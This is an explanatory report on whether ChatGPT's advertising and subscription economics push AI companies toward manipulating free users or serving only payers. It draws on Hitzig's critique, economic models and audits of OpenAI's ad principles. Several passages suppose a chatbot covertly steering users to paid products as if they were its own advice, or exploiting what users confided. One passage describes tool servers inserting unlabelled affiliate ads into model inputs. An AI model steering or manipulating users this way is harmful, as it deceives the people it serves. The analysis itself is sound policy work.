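# Whether AI companies' incentives favour manipulative or pay-only services over broad benefit

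## What is the worry, and what would broad benefit mean?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a guest essay for the *New York Times*, which DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reprinted. Her essay addressed a problem facing every company that offers AI to the public. These companies say their technology should benefit everyone, but someone has to pay the high cost of running it. Hitzig feared two outcomes: a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free, and one that serves only the few who can afford it.

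Hitzig does not believe that ads are immoral or unethical, and she writes that AI is expensive to run and ads can be a critical source of revenue. She is troubled by the material that ChatGPT's ads could draw on. For several years people have told the chatbot about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda". She calls the result an "archive of human candor". A company that uses this archive to sell ads can earn more if it uses the archive more freely and if people talk to the chatbot more often. OpenAI has published rules against abusing this position, but she thinks it is also building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

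Hitzig's prediction is about later versions of the ads. She expected the first ones to follow the rules, so early compliance is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence against it would be a company turning down substantial revenue to keep a rule. Her evidence that such rules erode comes mostly from Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later ended the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes it had marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. That is one precedent, from a company that earned almost all its revenue from ads. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, which should weaken its incentive to relax its rules, though by how much depends on how large the ad business becomes.

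Hitzig argues that if companies dropped the ads and charged everybody, the most powerful tools would go by default to those who can pay. She thinks companies can avoid both exclusion and exploitation, and calls the choice many people see between them a "false choice". She suggests they could keep access wide in other ways, for instance with a surcharge on business customers or with independent control over users' data.

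Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts some of this. In 2024 he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", a remark that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalled in *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). A few days before Hitzig's essay appeared, he answered a rival's mockery of the ads by saying that they bring AI to people who cannot afford a subscription, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig grants that point. The two disagree less about advertising itself than about whether a chatbot that depends on ads will keep serving its users once the revenue matters.

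### Who pays for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sorted ChatGPT's plans into those with ads and those without. The Free plan and the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, can carry ads and together form the ad-supported tier. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans carry none. Paying users also get more of the service. Go subscribers, for example, can send more messages, make more images and upload more files than free users. Developers and firms whose own programs call on OpenAI's models pay according to how much they use.

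All the plans are shaped by the serving cost, which is what a company spends on computing to answer a user's requests. A news website can serve one more reader for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each answer afresh on expensive chips that use a lot of electricity. A free user who asks twice as many questions therefore costs roughly twice as much. Fortune (2026) described running the most advanced models as "brutally expensive".

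Company accounts give a rough sense of the costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude and sells no ads, spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. That is probably more than the cost of serving users, since developing new models also takes computing. OpenAI burned about $8 billion of cash in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

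Most of the people this spending serves pay nothing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026; Hitzig had written of 800 million in February. Between those dates, OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so about one user in eighteen subscribed. If OpenAI charged everyone, the other seventeen would have to pay or leave. Some would surely pay, but without an extraordinary change of habit, a very large number would be excluded.

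Ads so far bring in little per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that they had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion at the end of August 2026. An annualised run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so OpenAI had not yet earned that billion. The rate comes to about $1 a year for each of a billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber at the American price pays $96. The ads were less than 200 days old and ran in some forty countries, so the figure will probably rise. For now, though, the free service must depend heavily on other money. Some of it comes from cross-subsidy, meaning that a company uses profit from one group of customers to cover losses on another, and some comes from investors, who will not fund the service indefinitely.

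How the figure rises matters for Hitzig's argument. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimated that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the return that Google's ads give. One known advertiser had paid $1.72. A single account is weak evidence, but if the gap is anywhere near that wide, either the price has to fall or the ads have to sell more. Some ways of selling more are harmless, such as better measurement of which ads lead to a purchase. Hitzig has in mind the temptation to use more of what people have confided, or to move the ad closer to the answer.

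### Where advertising becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or by hiding its purpose. Open persuasion makes both its purpose and its reasons clear, so that the person can judge them. Researchers emphasize different features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that manipulators pursue a goal without the target fully knowing or understanding what is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) starts from vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and treats secrecy as common but not essential. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets the strictest standard for the alternative, rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny.

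Few advertisements would meet that standard. A jingle gives nobody a reason to buy soap, yet most people would not say it manipulates them, because they know what an ad is and who paid for it. Ordinary advertising falls in a wide range between that standard and manipulation, and a chatbot can move it towards manipulation in two separate ways.

In the example OpenAI used when it announced its advertising plans, someone asks ChatGPT for Mexican dinner party recipes, and a labelled ad for a grocer's hot sauce appears below the answer. This is sponsored placement, because the company shows a paid item in a prominent position and the chatbot does not argue for it. The user can see that it is an ad and scroll past. If the grocer instead paid for the recipes themselves to call for its sauce, and the chatbot recommended the brand as though on its merits, that would be active steering. If nobody told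 the user about the payment, the purpose would also be hidden. OpenAI's promise of answer independence, that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, rules out this kind of steering.

The other route works even when the ad is labelled. Suppose the user once told the chatbot that she dreads having guests because she thinks they pity her, and the ad system has learnt that people with this fear spend more on parties. It shows her a costly catering service, properly labelled and separate from the answer. The ad still exploits a weakness that she revealed in confidence. Labels do not help much here, but other rules might. OpenAI said that during its test it would keep ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics, and that users could turn off personalisation. Hitzig's fear about the archive of confidences is mostly about this kind of influence, which is much harder to detect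 than a hidden payment. An auditor can check whether an advertiser paid for a sentence, but to show that an ad exploited someone, the auditor would need to know why the system chose it and how it affected that person's judgment.

The taxonomy of manipulation in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts what a chatbot is ostensibly doing, such as helping or informing, with hidden aims, which include retaining the user as well as selling something. Ads are perhaps the strongest motive for manipulation, but a subscription service without ads still has a motive to manipulate its customers, because it gains when they find it hard to leave.

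The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree on where legitimate influence ends. Influence bought with a hidden payment is illegitimate under nearly any definition. Much of the dispute about chatbot ads will concern those that are labelled, personalised and effective, on which reasonable people can disagree.

### Three things "benefit everyone" could mean

The companies' statements of purpose are short and leave a lot open. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Google DeepMind's web page *Finding humour in AI* gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's mission is more about avoiding danger than distributing benefits. According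 to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company exists to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition" through transformative AI. The purpose in its legal charter is closer to the others and includes "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

None of these mission statements mentions price or commits the company to offering a free chatbot. OpenAI's used to mention money. In its tax filing for 2022, the company described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but Claims Journal (2026) reported that the phrase was missing from the version filed in late 2025. A company can therefore meet the wording of its mission in quite different ways, depending on which kind of benefit it has in mind.

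The simplest meaning of broad benefit is access, meaning that many people can use the technology, including those who pay little or nothing. OpenAI uses this meaning when it defends ads, which it says always support its mission and "making AI more accessible". Access is also the easiest meaning to measure, and by that measure a free service with a billion weekly users is a success regardless of its other effects.

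Benefit can also mean that the service is good for the people who use it. User numbers are weak evidence of this, since people return to many things that harm them. For example, a man who cannot pay his rent might ask a free chatbot what to do. The chatbot might steer him to a high-interest loan from a lender that pays the chatbot's owner, and present the loan as its best advice. He would be worse off for using the service, even though it was free and open to anyone with a phone.

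A paid service can have the opposite fault. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on personal agents that carry out tasks for their owner. At launch they were open only to subscribers on the Pro and Business Premium plans, as 赛博禅心 reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event. If dots worked exactly as OpenAI hopes, with no ads and no hidden aims, they would be very good for their users but of no direct use to the great majority of people who talk to ChatGPT. New products often start with the customers who pay most and get cheaper later, so a restricted launch proves little about intentions, but it does show that a service can be good for its users without being widely available.

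Finally, broad benefit can mean that the gains are widely shared, including with people who don't use the product. They might gain from a medicine that AI helped to find, or from a claim on the profits. OpenAI's structure includes such a claim. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with the same mission as the company, held 26% of the business after a reorganisation in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. If the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, the Foundation receives significant additional equity.

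How widely that money spreads depends on how the Foundation uses it. The arrangement also ties this kind of benefit to OpenAI's commercial success. A more profitable ad business would raise the value of the company's shares, and therefore of the Foundation's stake, whether the extra profit came from ads that people find useful or from ads that exploit them.

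## What does economics predict about ads, subscriptions and free access?

A chatbot that carries ads has two sets of customers, users who want answers and advertisers who pay to reach those users. Economists call this a two-sided market because what the company can earn from one side depends on whom it attracts on the other. Commercial television is the classic example. A station gives its programmes away because a larger audience raises the price of its advertising slots.

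So a company can profit from serving a person who would never pay for a chatbot, if advertisers will pay more to reach him than it costs to answer his questions. An invented example shows how much this depends on the serving cost.

### A hundred users

Suppose a company has 100 users, each of whom costs $2 a month to serve. Five will pay $20 a month for a subscription and the other 95 will pay nothing. If the company serves only subscribers, it collects $100, spends $10 and earns $90. If it serves all 100 without ads, it still collects $100 but spends $200, so it loses $100. If it serves all 100 and ads bring in $3 a month for each free user, it collects another $285 and earns $185, more than under either of the other plans.

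If the serving cost then rises to $6, perhaps because people give the chatbot longer tasks, the ad-supported plan still takes in $385 but costs $600 to run, a loss of $215. Charging everyone earns $70. Higher serving costs therefore favour excluding people who don't pay over serving them with ads.

The switch comes at a serving cost of $3, which equals the ad revenue from a free user. At $3.50, the ad-supported plan still earns $35, but charging everyone would earn $82.50. A company that cared only about profit would close the free plan, while one that cared about broad benefit could keep it and accept the smaller profit.

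At the $6 cost, the company could also give free users a weaker model that costs $2 a month to run. If the ads still brought in $3, it would earn $165. Everyone would have a chatbot, but 95 of them would have the weaker model.

### Making the cheap plan worse

The example assumes that the five subscribers keep paying once there is a free plan, but they need a reason to. If a subscriber switches to the free plan, the company loses $20 in subscription revenue and gains $3 in ad revenue. Each new free user costs $2 to serve and so adds only $1 in profit, which means the company needs 17 of them to make up the difference. It therefore has a motive to keep the free plan noticeably worse than the paid one, even where improving it would cost very little.

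In what economists call menu pricing, a company that doesn't know how much each user would pay offers several plans and lets people choose. If the cheaper plan is too good, people who would have paid more choose it too. To prevent this, sellers sometimes deliberately make a product worse, producing what economists call "damaged goods". Ads are a convenient way to do this because advertisers pay the company to show them.

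Sato (2019), in *Freemium as optimal menu pricing*, found that under certain conditions, an advertising platform free to offer any combination of fees and ads does best with just two plans, one full of ads and one with none. In the working paper behind that article, Sato (2017), users differ in how much each ad annoys them, but for any one user each extra ad is as annoying as the last. If showing a certain kind of user one more ad earns the platform more than it loses in fees, the same is true of every further ad, so the platform shows some users the maximum number of ads and the rest none. When advertisers will pay enough relative to what the service is worth to users, the fee for the basic plan falls to zero, which gives the familiar pairing of a free version and a premium one.

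Older work on television supports the same conclusion. Peitz and Valletti (2008), in *Content and advertising in the media*, compared free-to-air stations, which earn money only from ads, with pay-TV stations, which can also charge viewers. If viewers strongly dislike ads, free stations carry more of them than pay stations do, because a pay station that cuts its ads can recover some of the lost revenue through a higher fee and a free station can't. Free stations also tend to offer programmes more similar to each other's than pay stations do.

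This analysis treats an ad as a nuisance that the viewer notices and can weigh against the price. Sato concludes that a profit-seeking platform exposes fewer people to ads than would be best for society, since advertisers' gains count towards total welfare. That conclusion is reasonable for a commercial between two songs, but it is a poor guide to an ad that exploits something a user confided, because the advertiser's gain may simply be the user's loss.

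### A model built for chatbots

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, extend menu pricing to a service whose quality costs money to produce. They imagine a single company with no rivals. Its users differ in one respect, how much they value quality, which they know and the company does not. Call this valuation v and let it run evenly from 0 to 1. For each plan the company picks a quality q, an amount of advertising a (from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum) and a price. A user's benefit is then

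v × q × (1 − d × a) − price,

where d is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys. Ads might destroy quality by tilting a recommendation, or by making people too wary to give the chatbot the details it needs. Producing quality costs q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Ad revenue has two parts. One depends only on the amount of advertising, and the other, k × q × a, grows with quality, because a better chatbot learns more precisely what the user wants to buy.

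Without ads, this company gives the bottom half of its users nothing, mainly to protect the prices it charges everyone else; serving costs have little to do with it. Take a user with a valuation of 0.3. An extra unit of quality on her plan is worth 0.3 to her, and the company can charge her for it. But it also makes her plan a better fallback for the 70% of users who value quality more highly, so the company has to charge them less to stop them switching down. The gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7, for a net return of −0.4. For a user with valuation v, the net return is 2v − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5.

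Ads can reverse that decision. With a full load of ads, the return on the first bit of quality becomes (2v − 1) × (1 − d) + k. In one of the paper's illustrations, d is 0.6 and k is 0.2, so the return for the same user is −0.16 + 0.2 = 0.04. Because this is positive, she now gets a chatbot, though not a very good one. With those figures, the whole market divides as follows.

| Users, from lowest valuation to highest | Ads on their plan | Compared with a company that sells only subscriptions |
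|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | Full | No useful service in either case |
| Next 42% | Full | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some | Worse off, with lower quality |
| Top 15% | None | Worse off, paying more for the same service |

Surprisingly, the people in the last row, who never see ads, are worse off because other people see them. The plans just below theirs have become worse, so their alternatives are less attractive and the company can charge them more. Using these figures in the formulas, I calculate that their price rises by roughly 5% to 8%. The 42% who benefit gain little, and the top third lose about four times as much in total, so users as a group are worse off even though more of them have a useful chatbot.

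Whether that counts against ads depends on whose gains matter. If company profit is counted along with users' benefits, ads always raise the total whenever an ad-free plan survives. The model also measures benefit by willingness to pay, which tends to understate a service's worth to poor people. Someone who thinks broad benefit is mainly about those at the bottom could reasonably prefer the version with ads in the table. Even in that version, a quarter of users get nothing useful, and the plans that do help people can carry a small charge as well as a full load of ads.

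The effect of limiting ads depends just as much on the assumed values. When ads are more destructive (d = 0.9) and depend more on quality (k = 0.5), users' combined benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. In this example, the moderate cap improves the cheap plans and leaves enough ad money to pay for them. But in markets like the one in the table, where some people still get nothing, lowering the cap slightly below the maximum makes users worse off overall, because it removes the money that brought in the last few users. Ji and colleagues do not estimate d or k from real data, so a regulator cannot use their model to tell which of these markets it faces.

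The hundred-user example also needs correcting, because it gave each user either the full service or none. A real company can choose how good a service to provide, and in the model the cost of computing affects that quality rather than who gets a useful service at all. When computing gets cheaper, quality rises, nobody sees more ads, more people get ad-free plans, and no user is worse off. In this model, then, costly computing leads to a weak free plan more than to a lack of free access. Total ad revenue can rise even when users see fewer ads, because ads shown beside better answers are worth more. In one numerical example, halving the cost of computing raised total ad revenue by about 3.6%.

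In an extreme case, better answers could become worth more to advertisers than to the keenest user. In a version of the model with three groups of users, the company would then offer everyone a single free plan with top-quality answers and many ads, and no paid option to avoid them.

### What one user is worth

Actual ad revenue is far from that. ChatGPT's ads reached an annualised run rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $2.50 per user a year. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, or 96 times as much.

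In the invented example, ads brought in $3 per free user each month, but the real average is about 21 cents. Ads alone could cover the free service only if serving a typical free user cost less than 21 cents a month. Company accounts that combine serving costs with the cost of developing new models don't show whether it does.

The average has limits, and most of them make it understate what a user who sees ads is worth. It includes subscribers on ad-free plans, but leaving them out changes little, since only about one user in eighteen subscribes and some of those are on the Go plan, which carries ads. Geography matters more, because users in many countries saw no ads. In August the ads ran in just over 40 countries according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and in 89 according to EconoTimes. The advertising test covered only logged-in adults, and free users could turn the ads off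 in return for fewer messages (dfewer, 2026, *Advertising Will Change AI*). If half of weekly users see ads, the average for those who do is $5 a year, and if a quarter do, it is $10.

However, the $3 billion run rate reflects the busiest shopping days of the year. Before the holidays it was $2 billion, or about $1.67 per user. Revenue must also vary widely between users, since someone choosing accounting software for a firm is worth far more to advertisers than someone who wants help with a poem.

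Even at $10 a year in ads, a free user brings in far less than a subscriber, which gives the company two different motives. One is to earn much more from each free user, which is the pressure Zoë Hitzig worries about. The other is to turn free users into subscribers. If a year without ads made these users just over four percentage points more likely to subscribe for a year, the extra subscriptions would bring in as much as the ads would have, before counting the cost of serving subscribers, who use more.

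### Patience, rivals and reputation

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, built a model around this second motive. Each time a free user asks something, the company decides whether to show an ad with the answer. An ad earns money immediately, while an ad-free answer makes the user more likely to stay and, after enough good experiences, to subscribe. The company does best by showing the ad only when it earns more than the ad-free answer is worth in the long run. The more a company values future earnings, the fewer ads it shows.

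In the paper's simulation of 500 users over 20 rounds, a company that always showed ads took in more at the start but lost users faster and gained fewer subscribers. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers at the highest initial cost, and the best policy lay between the two. A company that switched to ad-free answers later did not win back what it had lost.

This argument for restraint has merit, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues assumed that users leave when they see too many ads. Their simulation shows how much restraint follows if people behave that way, but it isn't evidence that they do. Second, repeated ads in the model can also lead people to subscribe sooner, which again gives the company the damaged-goods motive to make its free service worse.

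The other weakness bears directly on broad benefit, because the value of long-term customers mainly protects people who are likely to become customers, and most of the people free access is meant to serve are not. Under the cutoff rule, the company shows no ads to the users who are most bothered by them, or on the questions where an answer without ads does most to win a subscriber. It gains much less by withholding ads from someone who will never be able to afford a subscription.

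Competition should help users, because they can leave for another chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' model, better rivals make ads less worthwhile, but this result depends on the assumption that competition widens the long-run advantage of ad-free answers. Work on media markets suggests that rivals need not all move away from ads. Calvano and Polo, in *Strategic Differentiation by Business Models*, studied two identical broadcasters and found that when one moves towards charging viewers, the other has a stronger reason to be free and funded by ads, so competition produces one of each. OpenAI with ads and Anthropic without them fit that pattern, though two companies are too few to test it. Sato likewise found that the menu of one ad-heavy plan and one ad-free plan persists when a second platform enters the market.

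People who cannot pay face a more basic difficulty, because an ad-free rival they might switch to also has serving costs. In the example of the hundred users, a company that offered free access without ads lost $100 a month, and each additional free user would have cost it another $2. Such a company can operate as long as investors or profits from business customers cover its losses. If that funding stops, people who cannot pay can choose only among ad-supported chatbots.

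Both patience and competition also depend on users noticing when the service gets worse. Users notice an irritating ad, but they may not notice bad advice. Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may never have been necessary. Much of what a chatbot provides is a credence good. For example, a woman who asks which of three laptops to buy may find that the recommended one works, but never learn that a cheaper one would have suited her better. She can ask a second chatbot, but if the two disagree, she does not know which of them is biased, or whether either is.

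Chatbots' answers also vary from one conversation to the next, which makes a small bias hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot would recommend a certain brand half the time on its merits, and a payment raises that to 55%. An investigator would need several hundred answers to distinguish the change from chance, and a customer who sees one answer could not detect it. People seem to be aware of the problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, surveyed 48 people in April 2025. Nearly two-thirds called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, and the most common worry was about trust and objectivity. One participant explained that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice". The sample was far too small to represent the public.

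This also matters for Ji and colleagues' model, in which the company limits ads for its better customers because they notice the lost quality and will pay less for it. If they don't notice, they keep paying the same, and the company loses this reason to limit ads. The model assumes that the company sticks to its announced plans, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that users may find sponsored answers hard to monitor. They also cite an experiment in which labelling an ad for a product users had asked about reduced their trust in the AI. Honest labelling can therefore lose a company trust that it would keep by steering users secretly, at least until someone finds out.

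That leaves reputation, which works through scandal, when a leak, an audit or a newspaper investigation reveals to everyone at once what no single user could detect. dfewer, writing for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, thinks this is a weak constraint, and expects an ad-funded company to keep quality only high enough to stop users from leaving in large numbers. That may be right about slow, visible decline, but a company that sells more than ads, as OpenAI does, has more to lose from a scandal.

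The size of the ad business relative to the rest is therefore a fair measure of how strong this restraint is. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026. Ads, at an annual pace of $3 billion, are roughly a twelfth of that, though this compares a holiday run rate with a full-year projection. If secretly steering users raised ad revenue by 10%, total revenue would rise by less than 1%, and a scandal that drove away one customer in a hundred would cancel the gain. If ads made up half of revenue, the same steering would add 5%, and honesty would be more profitable only if the company expected a much bigger scandal or a much higher chance of getting caught.

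## Have OpenAI's promises about ads in ChatGPT held?

In May 2024 Sam Altman told a Harvard audience that he hated ads and that they were a "last resort" for OpenAI's business, as Deda (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Twenty months later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT and published five principles:

- Mission alignment: ads support OpenAI's mission and make AI more accessible.
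- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and always appear separately with a clear label.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

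OpenAI also promised in the announcement not to show ads near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics, or to anyone it believed was under 18. This promise applied only during the test.

The ad test began in the United States on 9 February, the week Zoë Hitzig resigned. She expected the first ads to follow the rules and later ones to break them. Up to December 2026, neither OpenAI's published policies nor outside audits of its ads show a clear breach of the five principles, but OpenAI changed its promise about sensitive topics less than three months after making it.

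| What OpenAI promised | Where it stood by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | No sign of a breach, but outsiders can check only part of it |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | Kept as worded, though OpenAI now exchanges more data with other companies |
| Users can turn off personalisation and avoid ads | Kept, though avoiding ads without paying means fewer messages |
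| No ads near health, mental health or politics during the test | Narrowed for health, mostly kept for politics |
| No optimising for time spent, and trust before revenue | Outsiders cannot check |
| Ads support the mission and wider access | Too vague to check |

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Advertisers in ChatGPT write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant, instead of bidding on keywords as they usually do on search engines. They also set the most they will pay for a click or a view. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system compares the hints, the ad's text and the page it links to with the topic and intent of the current conversation. If the user has personalisation on, the system also uses "select signals", which the guide does not list, from the rest of their activity in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details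 How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and serves the ad.

The auction weighs each bid by relevance, and the winner's price depends on the runner-up. OpenAI's guide does not give the formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by its relevance score and charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose someone asks for curry recipes. A kitchen shop bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.3, while a spice company bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. That gives the shop 1.5 and the spice company 2.4, so the spice company wins and pays 1.5 divided by 0.8, or about $1.88 a click.

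This helps users as long as relevant ads are also useful. But OpenAI's guide describes choosing ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", and by August most campaigns were either charged per click or optimised for results such as purchases. An ad can get clicks or purchases because it suits the user, or because it reaches her when she is easiest to persuade. Money also matters more in choosing ads than OpenAI first suggested. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, described picking the most relevant ad when several advertisers matched a conversation, and did not mention bids.

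Answer independence requires that no information about the ads or the bids reach the model that writes the answer, though the ad system can read the conversation.

### Do the ads change the answers?

The visible part of this promise has held. SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July 2026 and got ads on 12,974 of them (25.94%). Deda reports that all of those ads appeared below the answer, as a single sponsored offer. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), an academic audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, also found the ads clearly separate from the answer's text, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

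It is harder to tell whether payment affects the wording of the answers. SE Ranking checked whether ChatGPT's answers featured the companies advertised below them. ChatGPT mentioned the brand in 4.44% of cases and cited the advertiser's website in 3.63%. If advertisers were buying mentions on a large scale, those figures should be much higher. A small effect, such as a rise in mentions from 4.0% to 4.4%, is still possible, because SE Ranking had no measure of how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without the ads.

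Because free users can turn ads off, an auditor could run a better test: ask ChatGPT the same questions from free accounts with and without ads, and compare how often each brand comes up. This would still miss a bias that affected both sets of answers, for example if OpenAI had trained the model to favour its advertisers. Only someone with access to the training process could rule that out.

The format of the ads is also changing, which may make it harder to keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. In October 2026 OpenAI was testing display ads (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*). At the end of August it had said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Its January announcement gave the example of a user who sees an ad for a holiday cottage and asks it questions before booking. OpenAI could label that exchange and keep it apart from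 ordinary answers. But a chatbot would still be discussing a paid product with a possible buyer, and its replies would determine whether the ad was only a sponsored placement or actively steered the user. OpenAI forbids advertisers to imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, but that rule does not limit the formats OpenAI itself can introduce.

Ads can also get into answers without OpenAI selling them. Chatbots increasingly call on outside tools, such as a flight search, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) looked for ads in what such tools send back. The study confirmed 101,363 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, and found ads on few of them. The server's operator had usually inserted the ads, mostly as affiliate links, which pay the operator when someone buys. The model reads these ads before it writes its answer, and it can leave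 out the label that marks them as paid. A chatbot could therefore pass on a paid recommendation even if the company running it had sold no ad and kept its promise.

### What other companies learn

Press accounts disagree about how OpenAI shares data, largely because they treat two flows of data with different purposes as one. PPC Land (2026) reported that the 30 April privacy policy was the first in which OpenAI explicitly stated that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners. A reader could easily conclude from this that OpenAI had begun giving its users' data to companies that advertise in ChatGPT.

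OpenAI's own documents describe a narrower exchange of data. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), as updated on 10 September, advertisers can tell OpenAI what its users have bought from them, which helps it measure whether an ad worked. The data OpenAI sends out goes to "select marketing partners" so it can advertise its own products on other sites. On a help page, OpenAI gives the example of showing a free user an ad for the Pro plan. It says the partners may get a cookie identifier, an internet address, a scrambled version of an email address or phone number, and basic facts such as whether the person signed up for the free plan. It says it does not share conversations or uploaded files with them.

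The scrambling gives less anonymity than it might seem to, because a social network that already knows someone's email address can scramble it in the same way and look for a match. OpenAI says partners can use the identifiers this way. The partner can then learn that a particular account holder uses ChatGPT, though not what she talks about.

On this evidence, OpenAI has kept its January promise, which was about advertisers and selling data, but it has dropped a different commitment. Its June 2025 privacy policy, still in force when it announced the ads, ruled out sharing personal data for what American state laws call cross-context behavioural advertising, as Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* noted at the time. OpenAI now accepts that its work with marketing partners counts as such sharing, and lets users opt out.

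The flow of data to OpenAI has also grown, at least on paper. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026 said that the company "may receive" information from advertisers and gave measuring and improving its ads as an example use. The September version said that OpenAI "receives" this information and can use it for any purpose in the policy, including personalising ads. It also added users' "ads history and interests" to the data that OpenAI collects on the Free and Go plans. These changes don't give advertisers access to conversations, but they give the ad system more data.

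Advertisers can still learn something about a person who clicks on their ad. OpenAI gives them only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and they cannot see the conversations in which their ads appeared, but they can add tracking codes to their links. Suppose a removal company runs one ad with hints about expecting a baby and another with hints about retirement, each with its own link. When someone clicks on the first ad and asks for a quote, the company can guess that they are expecting a baby. The guess will sometimes be wrong, since hints only guide the matching and SE Ranking found that 14.35% of ads were no closer to their prompt than to a random one. Search ads reveal information in much the same way, though people usually tell a search engine less.

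### Past chats and the off switch

Hitzig worried most about the "archive of human candor", meaning what people have confided to ChatGPT over the years. In January OpenAI described ads based on the user's current conversation. When the test began 24 days later, OpenAI was also matching ads to users' past chats and reactions to earlier ads. The January principles had mentioned personalisation, so this was not a breach, but the recipe-and-hot-sauce example would have led most readers to expect less of it.

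Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ads do not use past chats or memories, but this is true only of some users. In the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, OpenAI uses past chats for ads only if the user consents, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). Users who refuse can choose generic ads, which depend on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, or a free version with no ads and tighter limits.

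Americans have weaker protection than Europeans. Their policy does not require consent to personalisation, and OpenAI's promise that they can turn it off suggests that it is on by default. Those who turn it off still see ads that match the current conversation. To avoid ads, they can buy the Plus plan or a more expensive one, or use the Free plan with fewer messages. Go subscribers have to upgrade or give up what they pay for. OpenAI has kept its promise of choice, but users who want no ads must either pay more or accept a more limited service. The European version shows that OpenAI can also run ads without using people's past chats unless they agree.

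OpenAI's placement rules do not fully protect the archive either. They determine which conversations can carry an ad, but something a user says in an ad-free conversation could still influence an ad she sees later. For example, a man might tell ChatGPT on Monday that he has been lonely since his divorce and see no ads, then see one on Tuesday when he asks about cruises. Whether Monday's conversation helps to choose that ad depends on those unlisted "select signals". OpenAI states in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which should cover a medical diagnosis. Loneliness is less clearly "sensitive data" in the legal sense, but an ad could exploit it.

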